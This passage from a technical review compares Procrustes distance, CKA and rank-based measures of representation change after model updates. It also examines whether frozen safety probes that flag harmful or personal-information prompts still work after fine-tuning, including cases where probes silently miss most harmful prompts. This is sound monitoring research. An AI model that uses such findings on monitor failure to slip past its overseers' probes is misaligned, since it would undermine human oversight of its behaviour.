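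Galichin and colleagues then ran identical text through both versions and selected the tokens for which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on depth. For each selected token, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and got values between 0.1 and 0.5. The autoencoders use 100 features per token, so the two versions shared about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning makes existing features fire in different contexts instead of creating new ones.

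Two other studies partly support this view. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also finds that fine-tuning repurposes features shared by both versions, but that it suppresses some of the base model's features too. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested how well autoencoders reconstruct the refusal direction in a Gemma chat model. The base model's autoencoder produced a reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original, which rose to 0.98 after further training on chat data. The base model's features therefore capture most, but not all, of this direction.

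The low overlap is harder to interpret because an autoencoder that keeps only the 100 strongest features can swap some of them after a small, harmless change in the activation. Measuring the overlap after adding random noise as large as the observed change would show how much of the drift comes from this swapping. Galichin and colleagues also selected tokens whose activations had moved a long way, so the figures don't describe typical tokens.

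The template problem also affects their study of refusal, because the chat model received its template and the base model a simpler format. They picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in each version of Gemma-2-2B, and only five were the same. Using the chat model's 64 features to reconstruct and remove the refusal direction cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, while using the base model's 64 cut it only to about 70%. The chat model's features clearly matter for refusal, but fine-tuning may not account for all of the difference between the two lists.

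An average over all inputs can hide feature drift. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* compared a Gemma 3 model with about 1 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples per task, using autoencoders trained on the original model.

| Training data | Activation cosine, layer 22 | Feature cosine, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
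| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests, for safety training | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Part of the contrast comes from the cosine scale. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. A large component common to all inputs also raises the cosine without carrying information about any particular input. The feature cosine, in turn, may overstate the difference, because small changes can push a feature across its firing threshold.

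But an average hides changes on rare inputs, even when a feature's role has changed completely. Suppose activations have length 1, and a feature fires with strength 0.3 on the 1% of inputs that mention weapons. After fine-tuning, it fires equally strongly on a different 1%, such as questions about cooking, and nothing else changes. The average squared distance is only 0.0018.

Tracking each feature separately can still miss a change if one averages over the inputs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one fixed autoencoder to successive checkpoints and records each feature's average activation and the share of examples on which it fires. Neither number changes in the weapons example. To detect the change, one has to compare the feature's activation input by input, as McCann did between seeds. The correlation between the two versions would then drop from 1 to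 about zero, if the test inputs include weapons or cooking.

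## Whether a larger Procrustes distance means changed behaviour

Researchers have tested whether a large Procrustes distance after an update means the model behaves differently by comparing distances with differences in accuracy across many networks. They usually also test CKA or similarity-matrix correlation, which compare two versions without fitting a rotation.

### What each measure responds to

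CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, measures how well the two versions' tables of dot products agree. For centred activations X and Y,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The CKA score is 1 if the tables differ at most by a scale factor, so 1 − CKA measures change. The numerator of CKA equals σ₁² + … + σ_d², where the σs are the singular values of XᵀY. The Procrustes distance uses the same singular values without squaring them.

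Similarity-matrix correlation comes from neuroscience, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* explains. The method computes the distance between every pair of anchors within each version, then correlates the two lists of distances. The variant in the table uses cosine distances and correlates their ranks. The Procrustes column assumes centred activations scaled to unit norm.

| Change in the new version | Procrustes distance | CKA | Rank correlation |
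|---|---|---|---|
| All activations rotate together | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| All activations grow by the same factor | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| All activations shift by the same vector | No effect | No effect | Effect |
| Different inputs grow by different factors | Effect | Effect | No effect |

Using ranks also hides any distortion that keeps the distances in the same order. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that such a distortion can still change CKA.

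Because CKA squares each direction's share of the variance, it can be much less sensitive than Procrustes distance to changes in low-variance directions. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), Cloos, Li and colleagues replaced the activations along one principal direction with random noise of the same variance. If that direction holds a share p of the total variance, their approximation gives a squared Procrustes distance of 2p and a drop in CKA of p² divided by the sum of the squared shares of all directions. Suppose one direction holds half the variance and fifty others hold 1% each. Replacing the activations along all fifty with noise raises the Procrustes distance to 1.0, out of a possible 1.41, but CKA is still 0.98, even though half the variance is now noise.

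Cloos and colleagues also adjusted random data step by step until it scored as highly similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one set of recordings, CKA came close to 1 before a classifier could read the animal's task from the artificial data as well as from the real data. They found no single score that was good enough for every set of recordings. On a Procrustes-based scale from 0 to 1, about 0.5 was enough for one set, while another needed 0.8.

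When there are few anchors and the layer is wide, ordinary CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random activations. A Procrustes fit also looks better than it should under these conditions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version of CKA.

### Tests against known differences in function

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and not to other changes. They first deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they checked how well a linear probe could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once the distance it produced exceeded the distance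 between two networks pretrained with different seeds.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |

PWCCA, a measure built on canonical correlation analysis, detected the deletions earliest but was too sensitive to the random seed. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two networks with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

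In their main test, Ding and colleagues assembled collections of networks and used the most accurate representation in each collection as a reference. They then measured how far every other representation was from the reference and how much less accurate it was, and computed the rank correlation between the two.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
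| Pretraining seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed, image models | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

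Procrustes was the most consistent of the three, but the high correlations come from drastic changes, such as comparing an early layer with a late one. The third row is closest to an ordinary update. It uses McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT, whose accuracy on misleading sentence pairs varied widely. Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary sentence pairs, so the activations on familiar inputs gave some information about behaviour on unfamiliar ones. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation unexplained. No measure was much use in the last three rows, perhaps partly because the accuracies varied less there.

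*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures and six tests. No measure was best throughout. CKA ranked first for language models but eighth for image models, while Procrustes stayed in the top half. For BERT models fine-tuned on film reviews, Procrustes distance correlated at 0.40 with how much two models' output probabilities differed, but at −0.14 with their gap in accuracy. Both results can hold because two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes.

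One of the six tests resembles a search for unintended changes. Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial marker of the correct label to the training data and varied how often the marker was right. A good measure should place models closer together if they learned to rely on the marker to the same degree. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Procrustes scored 1.00 for an image model but only 0.43 for BERT. Preprocessing also affected the score. In a test of whether a measure can distinguish BERT models trained on true labels from those trained on random ones, Procrustes scored 0.49 with activations scaled to unit norm and 0.86 without scaling.

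### Instruction-tuned models and the rotation claim

Raju compared Procrustes and CKA with a measure called Shesha, which equals 1 minus the rank correlation between the two versions' cosine distances. Raju applied all three to the last layer of 23 pairs of models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters, using four sets of 50 prompts. The average change was 25.1% by Shesha, 15.0% by Procrustes and 12.9% by CKA.

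Raju takes this as evidence that Shesha detects nearly twice as much change as CKA, but the percentages are on different scales, so a larger number doesn't show greater sensitivity. Raju also credits Shesha's advantage to its sensitivity to rotations, which CKA and Procrustes ignore, but that property belongs to a different score with the same name. That score splits one model's coordinates into two halves, computes a table of distances from each half, and correlates the tables. A rotation mixes the coordinates, so it can change the result. The score for model pairs uses distances computed from all coordinates, which a rotation leaves unchanged. *Drift Metrics*, in Shesha's documentation, lists the two scores as separate functions. The gap between Shesha and CKA on these pairs must therefore have another cause, such as the weight that CKA gives to the directions with the most variance.

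The pairs have other problems as a test of fine-tuning. Raju applied a chat template wherever a model came with one, so in some pairs probably only the tuned model received it, and part of the measured change may be the formatting effect that Nakamura found. The Procrustes scores are lower than the CKA scores in all 11 pairs with up to 1.1 billion parameters and higher in all 12 larger pairs. This abrupt switch suggests that something in the computation differed for the larger models.

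One pair has no instruction-tuned model. It compares Pythia-1B with a model trained separately on a deduplicated version of the same text collection. This pair had the smallest change by both CKA (3.5%) and Procrustes (2.6%). It serves as an accidental control and suggests that instruction tuning changed the other models more than retraining on similar data would have, although one pair from one family is weak evidence.

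### How much of the false-alarm problem is the threshold

Raju added increasing amounts of noise to 26 sentence-embedding models and measured the loss in classification accuracy. Procrustes distance had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the loss, compared with 0.937 for CKA and 0.927 for Shesha. These results are weak evidence about real updates, because accuracy falls as noise increases, so any measure that rises steadily with noise will correlate strongly with the loss.

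Raju then tested language models with LoRA additions of various sizes, counting any measure above 5% as an alarm. Procrustes raised an alarm in 44% of cases where accuracy fell by less than 1%, compared with 7.3% for both Shesha and CKA. A figure caption in the paper instead gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha. Both pairs of percentages match whole numbers of alarms out of the 124 cases the caption mentions (55 and 9, or 48 and 8), so the discrepancy probably comes from how Raju counted alarms. Either way, Procrustes raised about six times as many false alarms as Shesha.

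A 5% threshold is much stricter for Procrustes than for the other two measures. The table gives averages from the experiment with noise in sentence-embedding models.

| Noise level | Accuracy lost | Procrustes | Shesha | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.04 | 0.0% | 0.061 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.039 |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 0.315 | 0.208 | 0.171 |

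Doubling a small amount of noise doubles the Procrustes score but roughly quadruples the CKA and Shesha scores, because the length of a difference grows in proportion to the noise, while a correlation falls in proportion to the square of the noise. Procrustes therefore crosses 5% at a noise level of about 0.03, Shesha at about 0.10 and CKA at about 0.11. Squaring the Procrustes score, as Ding and colleagues do with the distance, moves its crossing point to about 0.145, above the other two. Squaring doesn't change which of two models has the larger score, so it can't make the measure better or worse at telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

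The measures perform similarly in comparisons that don't depend on a shared threshold. The AUROC on the LoRA cases was 0.988 for Procrustes, 0.990 for Shesha and 0.987 for CKA. With each threshold set to give 5% false positives, Procrustes detected 85.4% of the harmful cases and Shesha 90.2%. These percentages match 35 and 37 cases out of 41, so Shesha's advantage may be only two cases. Raju's explanation, that small disturbances accumulate in the many minor directions, fits the analysis by Cloos and colleagues and may account for part of the gap, but most of the false-alarm problem comes from a badly chosen threshold.

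The LoRA cases may also represent fine-tuning poorly. Raju gives their rank and initial scale but describes no training, so they appear to be random low-rank additions. Training changes a network quite differently, as the next experiment shows.

### Similar distances with different outcomes

In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) fine-tuned the text-embedding model E5-base-v2 in several ways. Contrastive training, which E5's developers also used, teaches a model to place a query near the passage that answers it. Masked-word training teaches it to fill in hidden words. Tonmoy measured change by CKA and by the share of each anchor's ten nearest neighbours that stayed the same, and didn't use Procrustes. The last two columns give the change in search quality (nDCG, in points) on web queries and on medical documents.

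| Update to E5 | Neighbours kept | CKA | Web search | Medical search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random low-rank addition | 97% | 1.00 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Contrastive, LoRA | 60% | 0.88 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Contrastive, all weights | 57% | 0.85 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Random noise in the weights | 57% | 0.88 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Masked words, Wikipedia, LoRA | 48% | 0.82 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words, web passages, LoRA | 43% | 0.81 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

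The random low-rank addition changed the weights as much as the contrastive LoRA update did, but it barely changed the neighbours. Tests on random additions may therefore be of little use for predicting the effects of trained ones.

Tonmoy mainly compares two LoRA updates trained on the same web passages. One lost 2.1 points on web search and the other 10.2. Their geometric change matches only loosely, although Tonmoy describes it as matched. The more damaging update kept 43% of the neighbours and the milder one 60%, so a threshold at 50% would have separated them. The closest match is between contrastive training of all weights and random noise. Both kept 57% of the neighbours, but medical search lost 1.6 points in one case and 6.6 in the other.

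The anchors in this table are web queries. Tonmoy repeated the measurements with medical passages as anchors, and both measures then ranked the six updates in the same order as their effect on medical search. The sizes of the measured changes still didn't match the sizes of the effects, since the last pair kept 68% and 67% of the neighbours. Six updates to one model can't establish a rule, but they suggest that distance predicts damage better when the anchors come from the task in question. The choice of anchors also changes the size of the result. After LoRA training of the image model CLIP, anchors from the training data lost 67% of their neighbours, while general images lost 29%.

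BERT provides a clearer counterexample. It was already pretrained on masked words, so more training of that kind changed it little. It kept 84% of its neighbours and gained 1.2 points on medical search. Contrastive training kept only 32% of the neighbours but raised the score by 16 points, from 7.0 to 22.9. A similar amount of change seriously damaged E5. A distance measures only the size of a change, so it can't distinguish the improvement from the damage.

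Theoretical results don't guarantee a closer link. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that two-layer linear networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, and the reverse. By contrast, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similar performance on every task that depends on them. But this result concerns what a newly trained classifier could extract from the activations, and the network's own later layers may use the same activations differently. Conversely, Davari et al. (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, easily changed CKA scores with little effect on the networks' behaviour.

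Errors in measuring behaviour can also create or hide a relationship between Procrustes distance and behaviour. Tonmoy trained two probes on identical E5 activations to classify banking questions. A probe with 2,000 examples and fixed regularisation reached 63.5% accuracy, while one with 10,000 examples and tuned regularisation reached 92.1%. During contrastive fine-tuning, the weaker probe's accuracy rose to about 78%, while the stronger one's stayed near 93%. A researcher using only the weaker probe would have linked the growing distance to an improvement that probably didn't happen.

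### Setting an alarm level

No fixed percentage works across models and measures, so the developer has to set the alarm level using updates they accept as harmless. For a fine-tuned model, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Fine-tune the old version n times on harmless data, with different seeds and the same method, learning rate and number of steps as the planned update.
2. Measure each copy's Procrustes distance from the old version at the same layer, using the same anchors.
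3. Use the largest of these distances as the alarm level.

If the planned update is harmless and resembles the trial runs, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 distances. The chance that it is the largest, and so raises a false alarm, is therefore 1/(n + 1), which is 5% for 19 runs and 1% for 99. These rates are averages over all possible sets of trial runs. A particular set of 19 runs has a one-in-twenty chance of giving a true rate above 14.6%. Using 99 runs and setting the alarm level at the fifth-largest distance keeps the average at 5% but lowers the 14.6% figure to about 9%. Watermark detection shows the same spread. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), thresholds intended to give 5% false positives gave between 2.4% and 8.6% across 20 random splits of the data.

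The harmless runs should also be of different kinds. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), another study of watermarks, set a threshold for 1% false positives on one model's ordinary text. The same threshold flagged 4.7% of human text and 4.5% of text from a harmlessly fine-tuned copy. The study therefore calibrated a threshold on each of four harmless sources and used the strictest. For model updates, the sources might be harmless runs on neutral text, on another topic and with a change of tone. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which monitors models for tabular data, uses 50 calibration rounds to set a separate threshold for each seed, because the scores of different seeds are on different scales.

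Checking many layers and topics increases the number of false alarms. With seven layers, ten topics and a 5% false alarm rate for each combination, a harmless update would trigger 3.5 alarms on average. A developer can instead divide each distance by its typical value in the harmless runs, record the largest ratio in each run, and set a single alarm threshold for that ratio.

An alarm calibrated this way indicates an unusually large change, which may be harmful or beneficial. *CANARY* (2026) used a stricter control for a detector of harmful fine-tuning data, testing it on models fine-tuned on a harmless legal persona and on random tokens. The detector did no better than chance at flagging those models, so it wasn't merely responding to fine-tuning. Procrustes distance would probably flag them, because it responds to any movement that a rotation can't undo.

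For a network retrained from new starting weights, setting the alarm threshold means repeating the old recipe with different seeds. This takes a lot of compute, and the resulting distances are so large that the alarm can miss real changes. In the deletion test by Ding and colleagues, the probe lost ten points of accuracy before the Procrustes distance crossed a threshold based on differences between seeds. For fine-tuned models, the threshold should therefore come from fine-tuning the same parent repeatedly, because those runs vary less and smaller real changes can be detected.

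## Whether old probes still work after an update, and whether realignment repairs them

Researchers fit a frozen probe on the old version and apply it unchanged to the new one. The result is easier to interpret than a Procrustes distance because the probe's weights define one direction in the old coordinates, and labelled examples have established what that direction indicates, such as whether a request is harmful. If the probe stops working after an update, the activations have moved in a way that matters for that property. The test also has practical value because developers already use probes to detect misuse of deployed models, as Bakker and Louizos note.

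### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes detected four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, whether it contains personal information, whether it concerns a high-stakes situation, and whether it is an unsafe request or a safe one with similar wording. Prompts for the last property came from XSTest. Each probe read the residual stream at the prompt's last token.

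Duan applied twelve updates: five kinds of quantization, three LoRA fine-tunes, the same three with the LoRA addition merged into the weights, and one QLoRA fine-tune. Testing five probes at each of six layers brought the total to 2,520 cases. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as failure.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
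|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is designed to preserve a model's outputs and mostly preserves its activations too, while fine-tuning can change both. Merging the LoRA update into the model's weights made almost no difference, so the damage to old probes comes from what the update learned rather than how the model applies it.

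The evidence is weaker than it looks, because all 720 LoRA cases come from six adapters, three per model, which Duan measured with many probes at several layers. When Duan repeated the safety fine-tune with three seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024, which is substantial compared with the median loss of 0.037. The difference between LoRA and quantization is large enough to hold despite these limits, but the exact percentages could differ considerably with other fine-tunes.

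The damage also depended on which property the probe detected. The next table covers all twelve updates. Recall is the share of positive examples that a probe detects at the threshold that flags 1% of negative examples.

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change | Median change in recall | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.07 | 57.1% |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.10 | 35.9% |
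| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.12 | 21.0% |
| Unsafe or only similar (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.03 | 7.9% |

The high-stakes probes lost little AUROC but 12 points of recall, so recall at a strict threshold can fall seriously even when AUROC changes little. The personal-information probes did worst, perhaps partly because one of the LoRA fine-tunes taught the models to remove such information from text. But the XSTest probes stayed comparatively stable even though some of the fine-tunes taught refusal, so training on a behaviour doesn't always break the related probe.

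In 42 cases, Duan also trained new probes on the updated activations. These probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost, so in most of these cases the model still encoded the property linearly, but along a different direction.

### Why a turn need not hurt a probe

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured both how far the representations rotated and how much accuracy the probes lost. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to separate safe from unsafe XSTest prompts. Tsatsos then applied the probes to two successors of each model, the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. Every test used types of prompt left out of the probes' training.

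The safety direction, which points from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, turned by 17° to 35° between the base models and their successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A probe scores an activation x as w·x + b, where w holds the probe's weights and b is a constant. Moving x perpendicular to w doesn't change the score. A rotation of the activations can therefore harm the probe only by shrinking the gap between the two classes along w or by bringing variation from other directions into w.

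Suppose the classes differ by D along the probe's direction, with a standard deviation of σ within each class. A second direction has a standard deviation of τ and no difference between the classes. If an update turns these two directions by an angle θ, the probe sees a gap of D cos θ and a variance of σ² cos² θ + τ² sin² θ. The separation, in standard deviations, is

d′ = D cos θ / √(σ² cos² θ + τ² sin² θ).

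For normally distributed scores, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the result for D = 3σ.

| Turn | Spread of the second direction | Separation d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 3.00 | 0.98 |
| 30° | 0 | 3.00 | 0.98 |
| 30° | σ | 2.60 | 0.97 |
| 30° | 5σ | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 10° | 20σ | 0.82 | 0.72 |

How much a rotation harms an old probe depends on its angle and on how much the activations vary along the second direction, the one the probe starts to pick up after the rotation. If they don't vary along it, the gap between classes and the noise shrink together, so the probe's ranking stays the same even after a turn of 30°. If they vary a lot, a turn of 10° can add enough noise to hide the gap.

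The third row is Tsatsos's reference case, in which the classes form round clouds and the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of its separation. By that formula, the distilled models' probes should have kept 82% to 86% of their separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. They may have kept more because part of the turn was into directions with little spread, but four models are too few to establish this.

The transferred probes also had a modest loss that the small changes in AUROC don't show. Unsafe and safe prompts were slightly easier to separate in the successors, so a probe trained on the successor scored higher than the original probe had on the base model. The transferred probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than these new probes.

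Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation turned these by about as much as the safety direction, so there is no evidence that it affected the safety direction in particular. A rotation of the whole layer could produce this pattern, but so could many separate changes, and Tsatsos did not fit a rotation to distinguish between the two explanations.

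### Reconciling the small losses with the large ones

On XSTest, Duan and Tsatsos largely agree, since Duan's probes for those prompts had a median loss of only 0.005. Duan's largest losses were for personal information, which Tsatsos didn't test. Duan suggests that such a narrow property may lie in directions where the activations vary little. In the formula above, even a slight turn causes a large loss when σ is small, as in the last row of the table. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured these spreads. The prompts can't fully explain the difference either, because the standard probes that Bakker and Louizos tested on XSTest lost 5 to 10 points after training on refusals.

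The results for harmful requests are harder to reconcile. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) used prompts from WildGuardMix, as Duan did, and from Aegis 2.0. At the layers they selected in advance, no released update changed a probe's AUROC by more than 0.006. On their own LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, probes lost a median of about 0.009 AUROC, a quarter of Duan's median loss.

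Unlike Duan, Shire and Kim averaged activations over tokens and chose the layer and regularisation that worked best on the old version. They trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, while Duan used about 600. Some of these choices clearly matter. AUROC fell by up to 0.106 at other layers and by up to 0.157 with weaker regularisation. When they used the last token instead of an average, one update lowered AUROC by 0.048. Shire and Kim did not vary the model, data and amount of training separately, and they call the difference from Duan's results unexplained.

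### Ranking and threshold

A working monitor needs a threshold, but AUROC is computed without choosing one. Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old version, then froze it along with the probe. They tested 18 cases from 16 updates between public models. The table shows five of these cases.

| Update | New false-positive rate ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
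|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3 8B to Llama-3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2 7B, last step of post-training | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio is above 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the prompts.) The rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases, and in all 10 the probe also caught more harmful prompts. At one layer of the same Mistral model, the probe flagged 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5%.

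The fourth row shows the more dangerous failure. After the update, the probe flagged far fewer benign prompts, but it also missed almost two thirds of the harmful ones. AUROC barely changed whether the probe became too strict or too lax, so it could not distinguish between the two failures.

CKA also did not predict the increase in false positives. The false-positive rate tripled even though CKA between the two Llama base models was at least 0.993 at every layer that Shire and Kim measured.

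Shire and Kim explain most of the changes with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign prompts' scores. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, an old score s becomes

μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀.

They apply this formula to every old score and count how many results reach the threshold. In 90.5% of 63 cases across several layers, the modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one. Shifting the mean alone achieved this in 73.0%. Many of these rates had hardly changed, so they were easy to match. Among the 22 cases where the rate changed, the two-number model was right in 77% and the shift alone in 41%. The model uses scores from after the update, so it can explain a change but can't forecast it.

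Small changes in a probe's scores can greatly change how often it flags benign prompts. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. An upward shift of 0.27 standard deviations doubles that rate, and a shift of 1.3 raises it to about 15%. With no shift, a 20% larger standard deviation raises the rate to 2.6%, and a 20% smaller one lowers it to 0.2%. At a 5% threshold, doubling the rate takes a larger shift of 0.36 standard deviations, and Shire and Kim accordingly found fewer doublings there (5 in 18 cases).

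Only a tiny part of an update's total movement has to lie along the probe's direction. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, and separately on safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Measure at the selected layer | General instructions | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the average benign activation | 29 | 51 |
| Cosine with the probe's direction (size) | 0.001 | 0.041 |
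| Movement along the probe's direction | 0.04 | 2.1 |
| Rise in harmful prompts caught | 4 points | 27 points |

The first row measures movement in units of each coordinate's standard deviation, and the third is the product of the first two before rounding. Total movement differed by less than a factor of two between columns, but the part that affected the probe differed by more than a factor of fifty. Each column comes from a single training run, but the comparison shows how a distance over thousands of coordinates can miss a change that affects a monitor. Centring would also remove this average shift from a Procrustes comparison of benign prompts.

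A developer can check the threshold without new labels by running stored benign prompts through the new version and counting how many the probe flags. Across layers, this count identified 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others. A rule that applied Duan's cut-offs to the drop in AUROC identified 2% of the cases where the rate had changed that much.

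### Which stage of training moves a probe

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on preferences between answers, and often reinforcement learning. Most of the movement in representations seems to happen during the supervised stage. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission, *Fighting the drift* (2026), which followed frozen probes through all three stages in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between the frozen probes and newly trained ones appeared by the end of the supervised stage.

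*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes that detect whether a model recognises a test. In OLMo models, the probe directions from the later stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other (less than 4° apart). Between the base models and the later stages, the cosines were 0.72 for the 7B model (about 44°) and 0.83 for the 32B model (about 34°).

For OLMo-2, Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate rose to 5.9 times its earlier value at the supervised stage, then rose by only 5% and 6% in the next two steps. This comparison is less controlled because the base model received plain text and the supervised model received a chat template. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared base models with versions trained from them by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, and the old probes' AUROC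 changed by at most 0.002.

A probe fitted after supervised training may still fail after later training stages, so it needs to be checked on every new release. The Mistral model whose probe began to miss most harmful prompts was already instruction-tuned before the update.

### Repair by realignment

If fine-tuning has only moved a property to a new direction, mapping the new activations back into the old coordinates should make the old probe work again. Duan fitted one matrix A for each combination of model, update and layer, using pairs of activations from the base and updated models on the same unlabelled prompts. None of these prompts were used to test the probe. The frozen probe then received Ax in place of each new activation x.

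Duan doesn't specify whether the matrix A was a rotation or a less constrained linear map, as Shire and Kim also point out. The results are therefore evidence that a linear map can repair a probe, but not that a rotation is enough.

Duan tested 216 cases, of which 105 needed no repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, including 51 for personal information. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71. Typical results were much better, with the best realigned probes for personal information averaging 0.853 to 0.861 across three updates, compared with 0.855 before them. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the repair depended on pairing the activations correctly.

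*Fighting the drift* reports less complete success. According to Shire and Kim, alignment without labels closed much of the gap, but it sometimes did worse than a newly trained probe and sometimes worse than the frozen one. Duan's success in every case may be partly due to the easy standard.

Shire and Kim tested two known maps, a Procrustes rotation and an unrestricted linear map fitted by ridge regression, which penalizes large entries. They fitted both on 1,000 stored benign prompts and kept the old probe and threshold. AUROC stayed high in every case, as it had without repair. The table shows how often the false-positive rate still differed from its 1% target by more than a factor of 1.5.

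| Updates | Off target after Procrustes | Off target after ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, mostly to instruct versions | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Mostly instruction-tuned models | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Ridge regression may do worse because it pulls its outputs towards the average, which can narrow the spread of the scores and change how many reach the threshold. But Shire and Kim's more specific predictions about the spread failed. When they fitted the maps on harmful and benign prompts together and averaged over all layers, the rotation was better for only two of seven model pairs. A rotation's advantage therefore depends on the anchors and the probe.

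The rotation often missed the target, which is unsurprising because a Procrustes fit minimises the total squared distance over all coordinates, while the false-positive rate depends on one direction. An error of about a quarter of a standard deviation in that direction can double the rate. With 1,000 anchors and up to 4,096 coordinates, much of the rotation is also undetermined.

### Resetting the threshold

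A simpler repair, which doesn't change the activations, is to run the stored benign prompts through the new version and move the probe's threshold so that it again flags 1% of them. In the nine cases from the first row of the table, this brought the average false-positive rate on other benign prompts to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

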